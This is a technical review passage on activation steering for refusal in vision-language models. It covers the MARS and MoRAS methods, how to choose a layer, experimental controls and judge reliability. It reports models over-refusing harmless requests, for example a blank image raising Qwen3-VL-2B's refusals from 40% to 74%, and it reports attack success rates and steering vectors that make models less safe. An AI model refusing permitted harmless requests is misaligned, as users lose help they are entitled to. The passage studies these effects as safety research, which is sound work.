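In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an image with no content makes models refuse more, as it would be expected to if images in general moved models towards refusal. They added a blank white image to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful text requests and measured how readily each model refused across both sets. They tested 17 models, five of them with reasoning both off and on, which gave 22 settings.

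The blank image had a clear effect in 17 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and more lenient in 7. In Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 40.0% to 74.1%. It had opposite effects on two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one trained to reason at length and one not. Photographs usually had about the same effect as the blank image, so the presence of an image, rather than its content, accounts for much of the change.

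Zhang, Feng and colleagues say this refutes the conclusion of *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusal depends mainly on the text, not the image, but the two sets of results conflict less than that suggests. Five of the ten models in the earlier comparison refused over 90% of directly harmful requests with any image or none, so an image could not increase refusals much. The harmless requests in the blank-image test sound risky, so it is less certain whether models will refuse them.

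Zou and colleagues found that images moved activations away from refusal in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They replaced each image with a caption and measured how activations shifted from the text version to the image version. This shift had a cosine similarity with the direction from unsafe to safe text of above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank images also shifted activations towards the safe side.

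This result is compatible with the finding that image activations align with the refusal direction, because Zou and colleagues measured the change that an image causes, while D'Incà and colleagues took the cosine of the whole activation with the refusal direction. Suppose that answered texts have an average projection of 8 on the refusal direction, refused texts average 12, and an image request projects to 9 but would have projected to 11 as text. Its projection is positive, even though the image has moved it away from refusal. A positive cosine between a raw activation and the refusal direction therefore doesn't show that images make a model more cautious.

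A correction that worked in an older model may also fail in a newer one. Zou and colleagues proposed ShiftDC, which removes the part of an image's shift that lies along the safety direction. With harmful text printed in images, it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful replies on MM-SafetyBench from 69.3% to 39.7%. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-VL-8B, unsafe replies became more common on five of eight tests. A blank image makes Qwen3-VL-8B stricter, so ShiftDC may have had no loss of caution to correct.

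### Refusal vectors for individual inputs

MARS adds the same direction to every input that it steers. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, compute a new vector for each input and scale it by an estimate of risk. Their method, MoRAS, first has the model describe the image in one sentence. It then adds this description and a safety instruction to the query, and compares the model's first three output tokens with those of typical refusals. The similarity S determines the risk:

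risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(S − S_b)))

Here S_b is the average similarity on 100 calibration queries, and a controls how sharply the risk rises as similarity increases. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, S_b is 0.71 and a is 16, so a similarity of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.03 and a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.95.

The model then answers the original query, and MoRAS steers the last layer for the first three tokens of the reply:

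h′ = h + risk × (μ − h)

The vector μ is the average activation at the same token position when the model responds to harmful text. A risk of 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and a risk of 1 replaces it with μ. At the last layer, the activation directly determines the next word, so a high risk almost forces the model to begin with a typical refusal.

The team compared this with a global refusal vector, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless text. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over five benchmarks, when both kinds of vector used the same harmful queries.

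| Vector | Layer 14 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Global | 29.2% | 16.7% |
| Input-specific | 11.4% | 6.7% |

The input-specific vector clearly works better, but the comparison does not isolate the benefit of a better direction. If μ_s is the average activation for harmless text, then

μ − h = (μ − μ_s) + (μ_s − h)

The first term is the global vector. The second moves the activation to the average for harmless text. Like centring, this removes the modality gap between image and text requests, but it also discards the content of the particular request. The second term also changes the length of the step. A fairer test would give the global vector the same length as the combined step, or apply it after centring.

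MoRAS had small side effects because it barely changes low-risk inputs. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet stayed at 30.5, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.0% to 7.2% on XSTest and from 23.4% to 27.7% on OR-Bench. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt instead raised the XSTest rate to 46.0%. MoRAS has to generate an image description and process a second prompt for each query, so it needs more computation than MARS, which adds almost none.

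## Which layer should be steered?

The most direct way to choose a layer is to steer at each candidate and compare the outputs. The best layer is usually in the middle of the network, but it varies with the model, the behaviour and even the input. Methods that need less compute can narrow the search, but most measure how well a layer represents a behaviour, not whether steering there changes the output.

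| Method | What it requires | Steered runs needed to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sweep | Test inputs and a way to score the outputs | One for every layer and strength |
| Separation or agreement score | Stored activations from contrastive examples | None |
| Gradient estimate | Examples of the behaviour and a backward pass | None |
| Predicted layer for each input | A sweep for each training input, then a trained predictor | Many, but only before deployment |
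| Learned gates | Training examples of steered answers | None, but the gates need training |

### Sweeping the layers

Parekh and colleagues chose layer 15 of LLaVA-1.5 for safety by steering 200 training queries at every third layer from 0 to 30, one layer at a time. They used the same harmful-activity completions for all queries. They counted the answers that contained "harmful", "dangerous" or "not safe", and also read a few answers. By both checks, steering worked best at the middle layers, particularly layer 15. The sweep required only 2,200 answers, and the team ran it before training the auxiliary network.

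Counting warning words measures whether the model warns the user, but not whether the warning is appropriate. A layer where steering made the model call everything dangerous would score well, and the harmful-activity vector did have this fault on financial questions. For hallucination, the team chose layer 14 by measuring accuracy on 600 POPE questions at 13 layers. This is a better test because a wrong answer can't raise the score.

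*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of contrastive activation addition at a range of layers in text-only Llama 3 models, using multiple-choice questions about traits such as honesty and power-seeking. At strengths of 1 and −1, steering had the largest effect at layer 15 in the 8-billion-parameter model and at layer 29 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Vectors from 20% of the training examples had almost the same effect at each layer as vectors from all of them, so noise in the vectors probably doesn't explain the peaks. However, the results are averaged over all the traits, which may have different best layers.

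A sweep at one strength can also favour the wrong layer. Hao and colleagues found that positive steering increased the intended behaviour up to a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one, so a strength of 1 was about half of the useful range in the first and a sixth in the second. The useful range can also vary between layers. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) reports that in a medical vision-language model with 36 layers, activation vectors from layer 28 onwards were 10 to 45 times as long as earlier ones. A steering vector that changes the output at layer 16 may therefore have a negligible effect at layer 30 if its length stays the same, and a strength large enough to have an effect at layer 30 broke the generated text.

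Each layer therefore needs testing at several steering strengths, which multiplies the number of runs. The full sweep in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) took 110 steered runs for each combination of model and behaviour.

### Scoring layers without steering

*Sweep Less, Steer More* reduces the number of runs needed to choose a layer by using d′, the measure of separation along the steering vector that Braun used to predict reliability. Researchers can compute d′ from the activations they already stored to build the vector. In three language models answering multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's gain in accuracy, with 5 runs instead of 110. Trying the top three layers achieved 97% with 15 runs. The shortfall was largest for hallucination in all three models.

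*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) also scores layers before steering, then searches the promising ones. It found that the effective layers depended heavily on the concept, so testing every concept at the same layer can make steering look unreliable even when another layer would work well.

MARS, the method from D'Incà and colleagues that steers images and video with a refusal direction from text, relies on scores alone to choose its layer. The team used one set of harmful and harmless text requests to compute the direction and its two centroids, and a second set to test them. Each layer gets three scores:

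- Consistency is the cosine similarity between the refusal directions from the two sets.
- Separability is the share of requests in the second set that lie closer to their own class's centroid than to the other one, averaged over the two classes.
- Margin is the projection of the midpoint between the centroids onto the refusal direction, minus the average projection of the second set's harmless requests. A large margin means that harmless requests lie well on the harmless side.

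The scores have different units, so the team rescales each one to run from 0 at the worst layer to 1 at the best:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The layer with the highest sum of rescaled scores wins. Here is an invented example with three layers:

| Layer | Consistency | Separability | Margin | Rescaled scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
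| 20 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 4 | 1, 0.80, 0.38 | 2.18 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 9 | 0.67, 1, 1 | 2.67 |

Layer 30 has the highest total, mainly because of its margin. But the margin is a distance, so it tends to be larger where activations are longer. If the typical lengths at the three layers are 10, 20 and 60, dividing each margin by its layer's length gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, which rescale to 0, 1 and 0.5. Layer 20 then has the highest total, 2.80 against 2.17. Rescaling also stretches both separability and consistency to the full range, so a separability gap of 0.10 counts as much in the sum as a consistency gap of 0.30.

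D'Incà and colleagues removed each score in turn to see whether the chosen layer changed. It never did in the two Qwen models. In Molmo2, removing separability changed the choice to a layer where the steered model refused only 12.3% of unsafe images, compared with 68.1% at the original layer. Removing the margin instead lowered refusals to 57.7%.

In InternVL 3.5, the full score may not have found the best layer. At the layer it chose, the model refused 70.4% of unsafe images and 10.3% of safe ones. Leaving consistency out of the score led the method to choose a different layer, where the model refused 96.3% of unsafe images and 21.5% of safe ones, so the gap grew from 60 to 75 percentage points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much over-refusal a developer will accept, and the scores include no setting for this preference.

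Other scores computed from the same activations can rank layers in opposite orders, and only steering can show which order is right. According to *TopoSteer* (2026), an earlier method called LayerNavigator adds a measure of class separation to the average cosine between individual pair differences and the steering vector. *TopoSteer* instead proposes a score based on how widely the examples spread out. It proves that when this spread grows while the class averages stay fixed, its score and the separation score move in opposite directions.

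### Why the best layer to read may not be the best to steer

A steering vector changes the output only if later layers respond to it. For a small change, the effect on an output score, such as the preference for refusing, is approximately

effect ≈ α(v · g)

where g is the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation at that layer. Separation scores depend on v and on the spread of the activations, but not on g.

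A layer can separate the classes perfectly and still be a poor place to steer. Suppose v is (4, 0) at one layer, with so little spread that the classes don't overlap, and g is (0, 1). The dot product is 0, so adding v has no effect on the score. At another layer the classes overlap, but v is (2, 1) and g is (1, 0.5), so adding αv raises the score by 2.5α. High cosine similarity between the pairs' vectors doesn't guarantee an effect either. If every pair at the first layer gives exactly (4, 0), the average cosine is 1, but the effect is still 0.

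For safety steering in LLaVA-1.5, Parekh and colleagues read the query at layer 30 but steered at layer 15, because their auxiliary network predicted steering vectors slightly better from deeper layers. By layer 30, the activation contains plenty of information about the query, but few layers remain for an added vector to change the answer.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found a similar gap in three omni-modal models, which accept audio as well as text and images. The layer where a linear probe best recognised emotion ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through the network, while the best layer for steering stayed between 48% and 74%. The paper proposes that steering works where probe accuracy is above one threshold and the number of remaining layers is above another. With thresholds fitted to Qwen2.5-Omni, this rule picked the best layer, layer 20. But the fitted threshold for remaining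 layers was zero, so the match provides little evidence about whether the number of remaining layers matters. In MiniCPM, the rule was off by nine layers.

The best layer for probing is sometimes also the best layer for steering. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that both worked best at layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B. Probe accuracy was 99.4% at that layer and 98.8% at layers 22 and 23, so the probe alone gave little reason to prefer layer 21.

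Speech models gave equally mixed results in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026). For speaker gender in Whisper, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering across layers was almost zero, and the two peaks were at layers 9 and 23. For speaker age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64 and the peaks were one layer apart.

The choice of layer can also depend on the kind of probe. In the text-only Gemma-2-2B, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) detected a concept about sequences as early as layer 1 with a small nonlinear network. A linear readout, which converts the activation directly into word probabilities, could not recover the concept until layer 19. Choosing a layer with a nonlinear probe could therefore mean steering where no single direction represents the concept yet.

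### Estimating the effect from gradients

Attribution patching uses the formula α(v · g) to estimate the effect of a vector without adding it. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* applied it to behaviours such as backtracking (abandoning an approach) and expressing uncertainty, in text-only models that write out long chains of reasoning. The researchers computed a difference in means at every layer, set its length to that of the average activation, and estimated how much adding it would change the next-token prediction. They then averaged the absolute values of these estimates over 500 reasoning chains.

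Because the average ignores the sign, it measures how much the output changes but not whether it changes as intended. In the Llama model, some of the highest scores came from the first few layers, where the vectors closely resemble single word vectors in the embedding matrix (the table of input words). The researchers also compared each vector with the unembedding matrix, which turns activations into word probabilities at the output, and again recorded the highest cosine with any word:

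unembedding similarity = max over words j of cos(v, U_j)

Here U_j is the matrix's vector for word j. A high unembedding similarity suggests that the steering vector directly raises the probability of a particular output word, which may imitate a behaviour without producing it. For example, a vector for backtracking might only make the model write "wait" more often.

The researchers excluded the early layers where vectors resembled input words, then chose the layer with the highest score among the rest. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this was layer 12 for all four behaviours. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was layer 24 for adding knowledge and layer 29 for the other three behaviours. Steering at these layers increased or reduced the behaviours as intended on 50 new tasks, but the researchers did not test other layers in this way, so the results don't show whether these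 were the best.

### A different layer for each input

A single layer may not suit every input, even when the behaviour and vector stay the same. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) proves this with a tiny model in which one layer replaces negative numbers with 0. The model's steering vectors are (1, −6) before this step and (1, 4) after it.

For an input that starts as (1, −32), steering before the step gives (2, −38), which the step turns into (2, 0). This removes the unwanted change to the second number, and the behaviour score rises from 1 to 3. Steering after the step gives (2, 4), and the score falls to 0. For an input that starts as (1, 16), steering before the step lowers the score from 1 to 0, while steering after it raises the score to 6. The vector at each layer therefore has opposite effects on the two inputs.

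Gadgil and colleagues tested 13 behaviours, each with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, in the text-only Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They steered the models on each question at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a line to the model's preference for the answer that matches the behaviour, and used the slope as the question's steerability. Choosing the best layer for each question raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, compared with using the best single layer for each behaviour. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers from that single layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

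These gains are upper limits, because they come from choosing the highest of 32 or 40 values after seeing them all. A fairer test is to predict the layer for new questions. The team trained a small network to do this from an embedding of the prompt, using 40% of the questions for training and 50% for testing. They combined the network both with a fixed difference-in-means vector and with the input-dependent vectors of Parekh and colleagues.

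| Vector and layer | Steerability in Llama | Steerability in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector, fixed layer | 1.26 | 1.49 |
| Fixed vector, predicted layer | 1.50 | 1.68 |
| Predicted vector, fixed layer | 2.10 | 1.89 |
| Predicted vector, predicted layer | 2.36 | 2.07 |

Predicting the layer improved steerability by 10% to 19%, much less than the upper limits. Predicting the vector helped more, especially in Llama. But predicting the layer also made failures less common. In Llama with a fixed vector, it raised the share of questions that steering moved in the right direction from 75% to 85%. Most of the gains persisted when the team added text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the prompts, and they also appeared in the larger Qwen3-32B. Gadgil and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work.

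### One layer, several layers or all of them

Later layers can cancel a steering vector added at only one layer. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a language model at one layer, chosen for its probe accuracy, had no effect on behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the change disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers instead made the change last to the output. However, the study used the probe's weights as the steering vector, and a difference-in-means vector might have lasted longer.

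In the medical model, steering layers 8, 16, 20 and 24 together worked better than steering any one of them or a smaller group. Gadgil and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, steering the top two predicted layers worked best with a fixed vector, but steering a single layer worked best with predicted vectors.

Steering every layer can be much worse. When D'Incà and colleagues removed layer selection from MARS and steered all layers, the effects were severe:

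| Model | Unsafe images refused, one layer | Unsafe images refused, all layers | MMMU-Pro accuracy, one layer | MMMU-Pro accuracy, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 43.3% | 0.8% | 26.6% | 17.4% |
| Molmo2 | 68.1% | 0.6% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 70.4% | 75.5% | 36.5% | 18.0% |

InternVL 3.5 gained 5 points in refusals of unsafe images but lost 18.5 points of accuracy. Refusals almost vanished in Gemma 3 and Molmo2, possibly because the models no longer wrote coherent answers. Garbled text would not contain a refusal phrase.

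MARS's rule for setting steering strength may explain much of this damage. In the earlier example, the unsafe image at (1, 2) moved by its distance to the nearer text centroid, (2, 0), so its first number rose from 1 to 3.2. If the next three layers apply the same rule and nothing else changes, the number rises to 5.6, 9.7 and then 17.6. Once the image passes the refusal centroid, each step moves it further away and makes the next step longer. The ablation therefore changes the total amount of steering as well as the number of layers. A fairer comparison would reduce the strength at each layer to keep the total the same.

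*Selective Steering* (2026) compromises by steering only the layers where the positive and negative examples have average projections of opposite sign. But this condition depends on where zero is. If a component common to all inputs makes both averages positive, as the modality gap can for images, the method will skip the layer even if the classes separate well. Centring the activations first would avoid this.

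Another option is to let a model learn how much to steer at each layer. Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SteerVLM*, add one small trained module to every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. It receives the current activation, the activation that the layer would have had without steering, and activations from two prompts that describe the desired behaviour and its opposite. From these it computes a change to the activation, and a gate multiplies each number in that change by a value between 0 and 1:

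new activation = activation + λ(gate × change)

Here λ is the steering strength. A gate near 0 leaves a number almost unchanged, so training can turn steering down in layers where it doesn't help. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on 384 examples where the model had to describe an image or write a story about it with a particular attitude.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Gated steering at all layers | 0.78 |
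| Gated steering only at layers with strong effects | 0.75 |
| No input from the unsteered activation | 0.69 |
| One gate value for all the numbers in an activation | 0.59 |
| No gate | 0 |

The gap between steering all layers and steering only selected ones is small enough to be due to chance, so the remaining layers may contribute little. The gates matter far more, which suggests that steering all layers can work if something limits the change at each one. But the judge was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the same model that wrote the training answers, so the scores may partly reflect how well the module imitates that model's style. The module also learns its changes from 61,000 images with steered answers, so the result may not apply to a fixed difference-in-means vector.

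### What carries over at equal relative depth

A layer that works well in one model is a reasonable starting point for another if researchers convert it to relative depth, but it doesn't replace a sweep of the second model's layers.

| Model | Input | Layer | Relative depth | How researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Images and text | 14–15 | 44–47% | Sweep |
| Llama 3 8B | Text | 15 | 47% | Sweep |
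| Llama 3 70B | Text | 29 | 36% | Sweep |
| Reasoning model based on Llama, 8B | Text | 12 | 38% | Gradients |
| Reasoning model based on Qwen, 14B | Text | 24–29 | 50–60% | Gradients |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Images and text | 21 | 58% | Sweep |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Images and text | 23 | 64% | MARS scores |
| Gemma 3 4B | Images and text | 26 | 76% | MARS scores |

The preference for middle layers holds in both text-only and multimodal models. All the layers in the table and the best layers in the omni-modal models lie between about a third and three quarters of the way through the network. A sweep can reasonably start in this range and skip the first few layers, where vectors are often noisy or represent single words.

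The exact depth doesn't transfer between models. The layers chosen for Llama-based models, including LLaVA-1.5, are earlier than those chosen for Qwen-based models. The pattern also appears in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, which used one method for both families, so differences in method can't fully explain it. A single model can also have several candidate layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, MARS uses layer 23, but refusals of unsafe images peaked at layer 16 when D'Incà and colleagues steered without centring.

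*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tried to steer several text-only models at about 60% of their depth, to study how they recover from steering partway through an answer. In Llama-3.3-70B, steering at 41% gave clearer results than steering at 62.5%, perhaps because more layers remained to correct the steering. The best layer for observing recovery may therefore be a poor choice for a developer who wants the steering to last.

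The best layer also depends on which token positions are steered. The layers in the table mostly come from steering text positions or generated tokens. A sweep for visual tokens should include the early layers, where Rajaram and colleagues found steering most effective in LLaVA-Next.

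## What shows that a steering vector works?

A steering vector works if it changes the intended behaviour on new inputs, does so more than comparable vectors do, and leaves the model's other abilities largely intact. A changed output is not enough, because adding almost any large vector changes what a model writes. Each of these controls removes a different explanation for the change:

| Control | Explanation it removes |
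|---|---|
| New inputs | The vector suits only the examples it came from |
| A run at strength zero | The software changed the output |
| Several strengths in both directions | Any disturbance pushes the behaviour the same way |
| Random vectors of equal length | Any vector of this size has the same effect |
| Vectors from shuffled labels | Any vector built from these activations has the same effect |
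| Measures of output quality | The score improved because the text became garbled or repetitive |
| Unrelated tasks and harmless requests | The model became less able or more cautious in general |

### From a changed output to a causal effect

Researchers need three separate sets of inputs: one to compute the vector, one to choose the layer and strength, and one for the final test. If they choose the layer and strength on the test set, the best of a hundred combinations may look good by luck. Several questions often share a picture, so no picture should appear in more than one set.

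Steered and unsteered runs should differ only in the steering. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of text-only models, computed a vector from half of 100 items and tested it on the other half. The model always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not change the wording. A run at steering strength zero showed how much the software alone changed the answers.

If a steering vector works, subtracting it should have the opposite effect to adding it. In the text-only Qwen3-14B, Luo and colleagues measured the model's preference for the intended answer over a sycophantic one. Adding their vector raised this preference by an average of 4.23 logits over 128 questions, and subtracting it lowered the preference by 3.90. A vector that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce opposite effects. On seven of the questions, however, the preference moved the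 wrong way by at least 1.5 logits.

A random vector shows how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone. It can be large: in LLaVA-1.5, a random vector cut unsafe answers by about a third. However, two vectors of equal length may disturb a model unequally, because the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of every vector until it changed the next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount. They then compared the real vector's effect of 4.23 with three sets of 320 alternatives:

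| Alternative vectors | Effect that 95% stayed below | Number that exceeded 4.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random, within the eight dimensions of greatest variation | 3.84 | 0 |
| From shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 |

The four vectors that exceeded the real one had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were nearly the same vector. The real vector still failed the team's strict test against shuffled labels because of them. A vector for switching from English to French passed all the tests in two models, so the standard can be met.

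The number of random vectors that a steering vector is compared with limits how strong the evidence can be. With n random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a comparison with only one can't give a p-value below 0.5.

Output quality needs a separate measure, because a model that repeats one stock sentence can score well on the intended behaviour. Deshpande and colleagues steered two text-only models towards faults such as toxicity and hallucination, to produce training data for safety classifiers. They measured success with a model judge, coherence with a separate reward model, and diversity with statistics on vocabulary and repetition. Stronger steering generally increased success but made the answers less coherent and less varied. Only 41 of 136 steering configurations produced better training data than prompting, so a vector can have the intended effect and still be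 less useful than prompting.

Steering can start to reduce quality before it reaches its maximum effect. When Zeng and colleagues steered text in unified models, the concept was most visible at about 40% of the range of strengths they tested, but fluency had already fallen to about three quarters of its normal level.

### Refusing questions that an image cannot answer

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, applied most of these controls to three models that accept images (InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B). Their questions came from MoHoBench, a benchmark where the image never contains enough information to answer the question. The questions depend on missing context or a false premise, ask for a subjective judgement, or describe something too vaguely.

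For each model, the team ran 5,000 questions and recorded the activation at the last input token. They matched the refused and answered questions by category, then subtracted the average activation for answered questions from the average for refused ones. Because the questions were harmless, the resulting direction is less likely to represent dangerous subject matter than the usual refusal direction is.

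The team chose one layer and strength per model using another 250 questions, then tested the direction on 900 questions about 176 new images. They added the direction at the last token of the prompt and at each generated token. They used seven prompts: the question alone, and the question with one of three instructions placed before or after it. The instructions told the model to refuse if the image lacked evidence, if the request was harmful, or if the question should not be answered.

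Steering increased refusals in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval included zero in only one case, InternVL3-8B with the instruction about harmful requests before the question. The team tested one random and one shuffled-label direction per model, at the same layer and strength, with two of the prompts:

| Model | Prompt | Refusals without steering | Change with the real direction | Random direction | Shuffled labels |
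|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | Question alone | 13.9% | +8.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | Question alone | 26.6% | +4.4 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Question alone | 34.7% | +5.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | Evidence instruction first | 40.9% | +8.3 | −3.6 | −1.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | Evidence instruction first | 65.4% | +3.9 | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Evidence instruction first | 65.0% | +9.7 | −1.9 | −0.8 |

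Neither control increased refusals in any row, which is good evidence that the real direction does more than disturb the model. But each model had only two controls. If the three directions for each model were interchangeable, the real one would still have the largest effect in all three models about one time in 27. The team also chose the layer and strength to suit the real direction, which may have put the controls at a disadvantage.

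To check for over-refusal, the team asked each model to describe or summarise the 176 images in four ways. No model refused any of these 704 requests, with or without steering. Accuracy on 650 MMMU questions changed by at most 0.46 points.

The description test is probably too easy to detect moderate over-refusal. Suresh and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models to refuse unanswerable questions. Some versions refused about 95% of these questions, but they did not refuse any requests for descriptions either. A harder test would use answerable questions that closely resemble the unanswerable ones, and the team acknowledges that it had no such set.

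The direction is also not specific to missing evidence. When steering turned answers into refusals, 43% to 82% of those refusals cited insufficient evidence, depending on the model and prompt. Most of the others gave no clear reason. Steering also turned 2.0% to 4.9% of all responses from refusals into answers. When the model received only the question, steering raised the refusal rate for subjective questions by only 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

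Telling the models to refuse when the image lacks evidence had a much larger effect, increasing refusals by 19 to 45 points. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the direction can causally influence refusal, but not that an unsteered model uses it to recognise missing evidence. They steered only towards refusal and did not test whether subtracting the direction would make the models answer more often.

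### How reliable are the measurements?

All of these results depend on classifying the model's answers. The easiest method is to search for refusal phrases, as D'Incà and colleagues did for MARS. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 such phrases on 200 responses that people had also labelled. Of the responses the search flagged, 93% were real refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 real refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly.

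Searching for set phrases misses some refusals, which can make a steering vector appear to increase refusals when it only changes their wording. Suppose a model declines 100 requests in varied wording and the search detects 56 of the refusals. If steering makes the model begin every refusal with "I'm sorry", the search will detect all 100, although the model declines no more requests than before.

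A phrase search counts replies that apologise and then help as refusals, and such replies can be common. In the study of unanswerable questions, up to 33% of a fine-tuned model's responses combined refusal language with an attempted answer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) treats phrase rules as inadequate for such cases and uses two language models from different families as judges.

Researchers usually check a judge against people with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

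κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of refusal steering in models that accept audio, compared a judge's labels with human labels on 500 answers. The labels matched on 90.8% of them. Given how often the judge and the humans each chose "safe" and "unsafe", 51.2% would have matched by chance, so Cohen's κ = (0.908 − 0.512)/(1 − 0.512) = 0.81.

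That is as high as the agreement between the two human annotators in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, but kappa does not measure which way the errors go. The audio judge labelled 43 of 314 safe answers as unsafe, and only 3 of 186 unsafe answers as safe. With these error rates, a true fall in unsafe answers from 50% to 10% would appear as a fall from 56% to 22%, so the judge would understate the benefit of steering.

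The judge's error rates may also change with steering. All 43 safe answers that the judge misclassified began with a clear refusal and went on to discuss the danger or suggest alternatives. A refusal vector could make such answers more common, so researchers should check the judge separately on steered and unsteered answers.

A judge model that agrees with people on one task may not agree with them on another. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a Llama-3.3-70B judge was 98% accurate on 120 examples in a safety evaluation. With the same instructions, its kappa with people was only 0.48 for detecting refusals of harmless requests. Stricter instructions raised its kappa to 0.81, while WildGuard, a widely used safety classifier, reached 0.60.

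Subtler qualities are harder to judge. The judge in *PsychoSafe* (2026) agreed closely with people about whether a reply was a refusal, but its scores for psychological grounding were on average 0.56 points higher than one annotator's and 0.94 higher than the other's. A constant bias cancels when researchers compare steered with unsteered answers, but a bias that depends on style may not.

Repeating the analysis with other judges shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of judge. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) did this for a method that protects text models. Three other safety classifiers agreed with the original on 85% to 91% of responses to harmful requests. According to all four classifiers, the protected model complied with only 2.0% to 2.8% of harmful requests. This check can't detect an error that all the classifiers share.

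An automatic judge is sometimes too unreliable to use. Luo and colleagues found that theirs matched human ratings poorly, with a macro-F1 score of 0.56, where 1 is perfect, so they relied on three human raters instead. The raters found evidence that steering corrected factual errors in open-ended answers from a DeepSeek model, but not from Qwen, even though steering had strongly shifted Qwen's preference between fixed answers.

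### Side effects on safety

A vector may pass all these tests for its own behaviour and still change how a model handles dangerous requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that vectors for behaviours other than refusal made most of the text-only models they tested less safe when the vectors pointed away from the refusal direction, and safer when they pointed towards it.

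Developers should therefore measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, even when they steer something that seems unrelated to refusal, such as tone. Over-refusal, which MARS causes in some models, shows up only on harmless requests.

### Concepts that a probe can read but steering cannot change

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) compared probes, answers and steering in five small models, one of them in two versions. They used a driving simulator to make images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They trained probes to recognise the difference, then used the probes' weights as steering vectors while the models described the images.

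The table compares results for two of the models when the object was close to the camera. The probes read the last token's activation at the final layer. Guessing would be right 20% of the time for numbers and 50% for the other concepts.

| Model | Concept | Probe accuracy | Model's own accuracy | Descriptions changed by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Pedestrian present or absent | 94.8% | 87.0% | 50 of 50 |
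| InternVL3.5 | Number of traffic barrels | 96.1% | 74.2% | 20 of 47 |
| InternVL3.5 | Truck's left or right blinker | 99.9% | 50.0% | 26 of 31 |
| DriveFusionQA | Pedestrian present or absent | 100.0% | 100.0% | 40 of 40 |
| DriveFusionQA | Number of pedestrians | 82.2% | 83.4% | 3 of 38 |

InternVL3.5's activations contained almost perfect information about which blinker was on, yet its answers were no better than guesses. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. In a perceptual failure, a probe can't find the information either. A better vision encoder might fix a perceptual failure, but fixing a cognitive failure calls for better training in connecting visual information with words.

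Steering DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving, changed the number of pedestrians in only 3 of 38 descriptions. The model often gave a stock reply that the car was driving forward slowly. The team suggests that fine-tuning may have weakened the count's influence on the output. But the model answered 83% of direct counting questions correctly, so information about the count does reach its answers. The choice of vector, layer or open-ended prompt may explain why steering rarely worked, and the team did not search for the best settings.

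Steering also failed to change the models' answers about which way a bicycle was moving. Probes identified the direction with 75% to 87% accuracy, but the models answered at or below chance.

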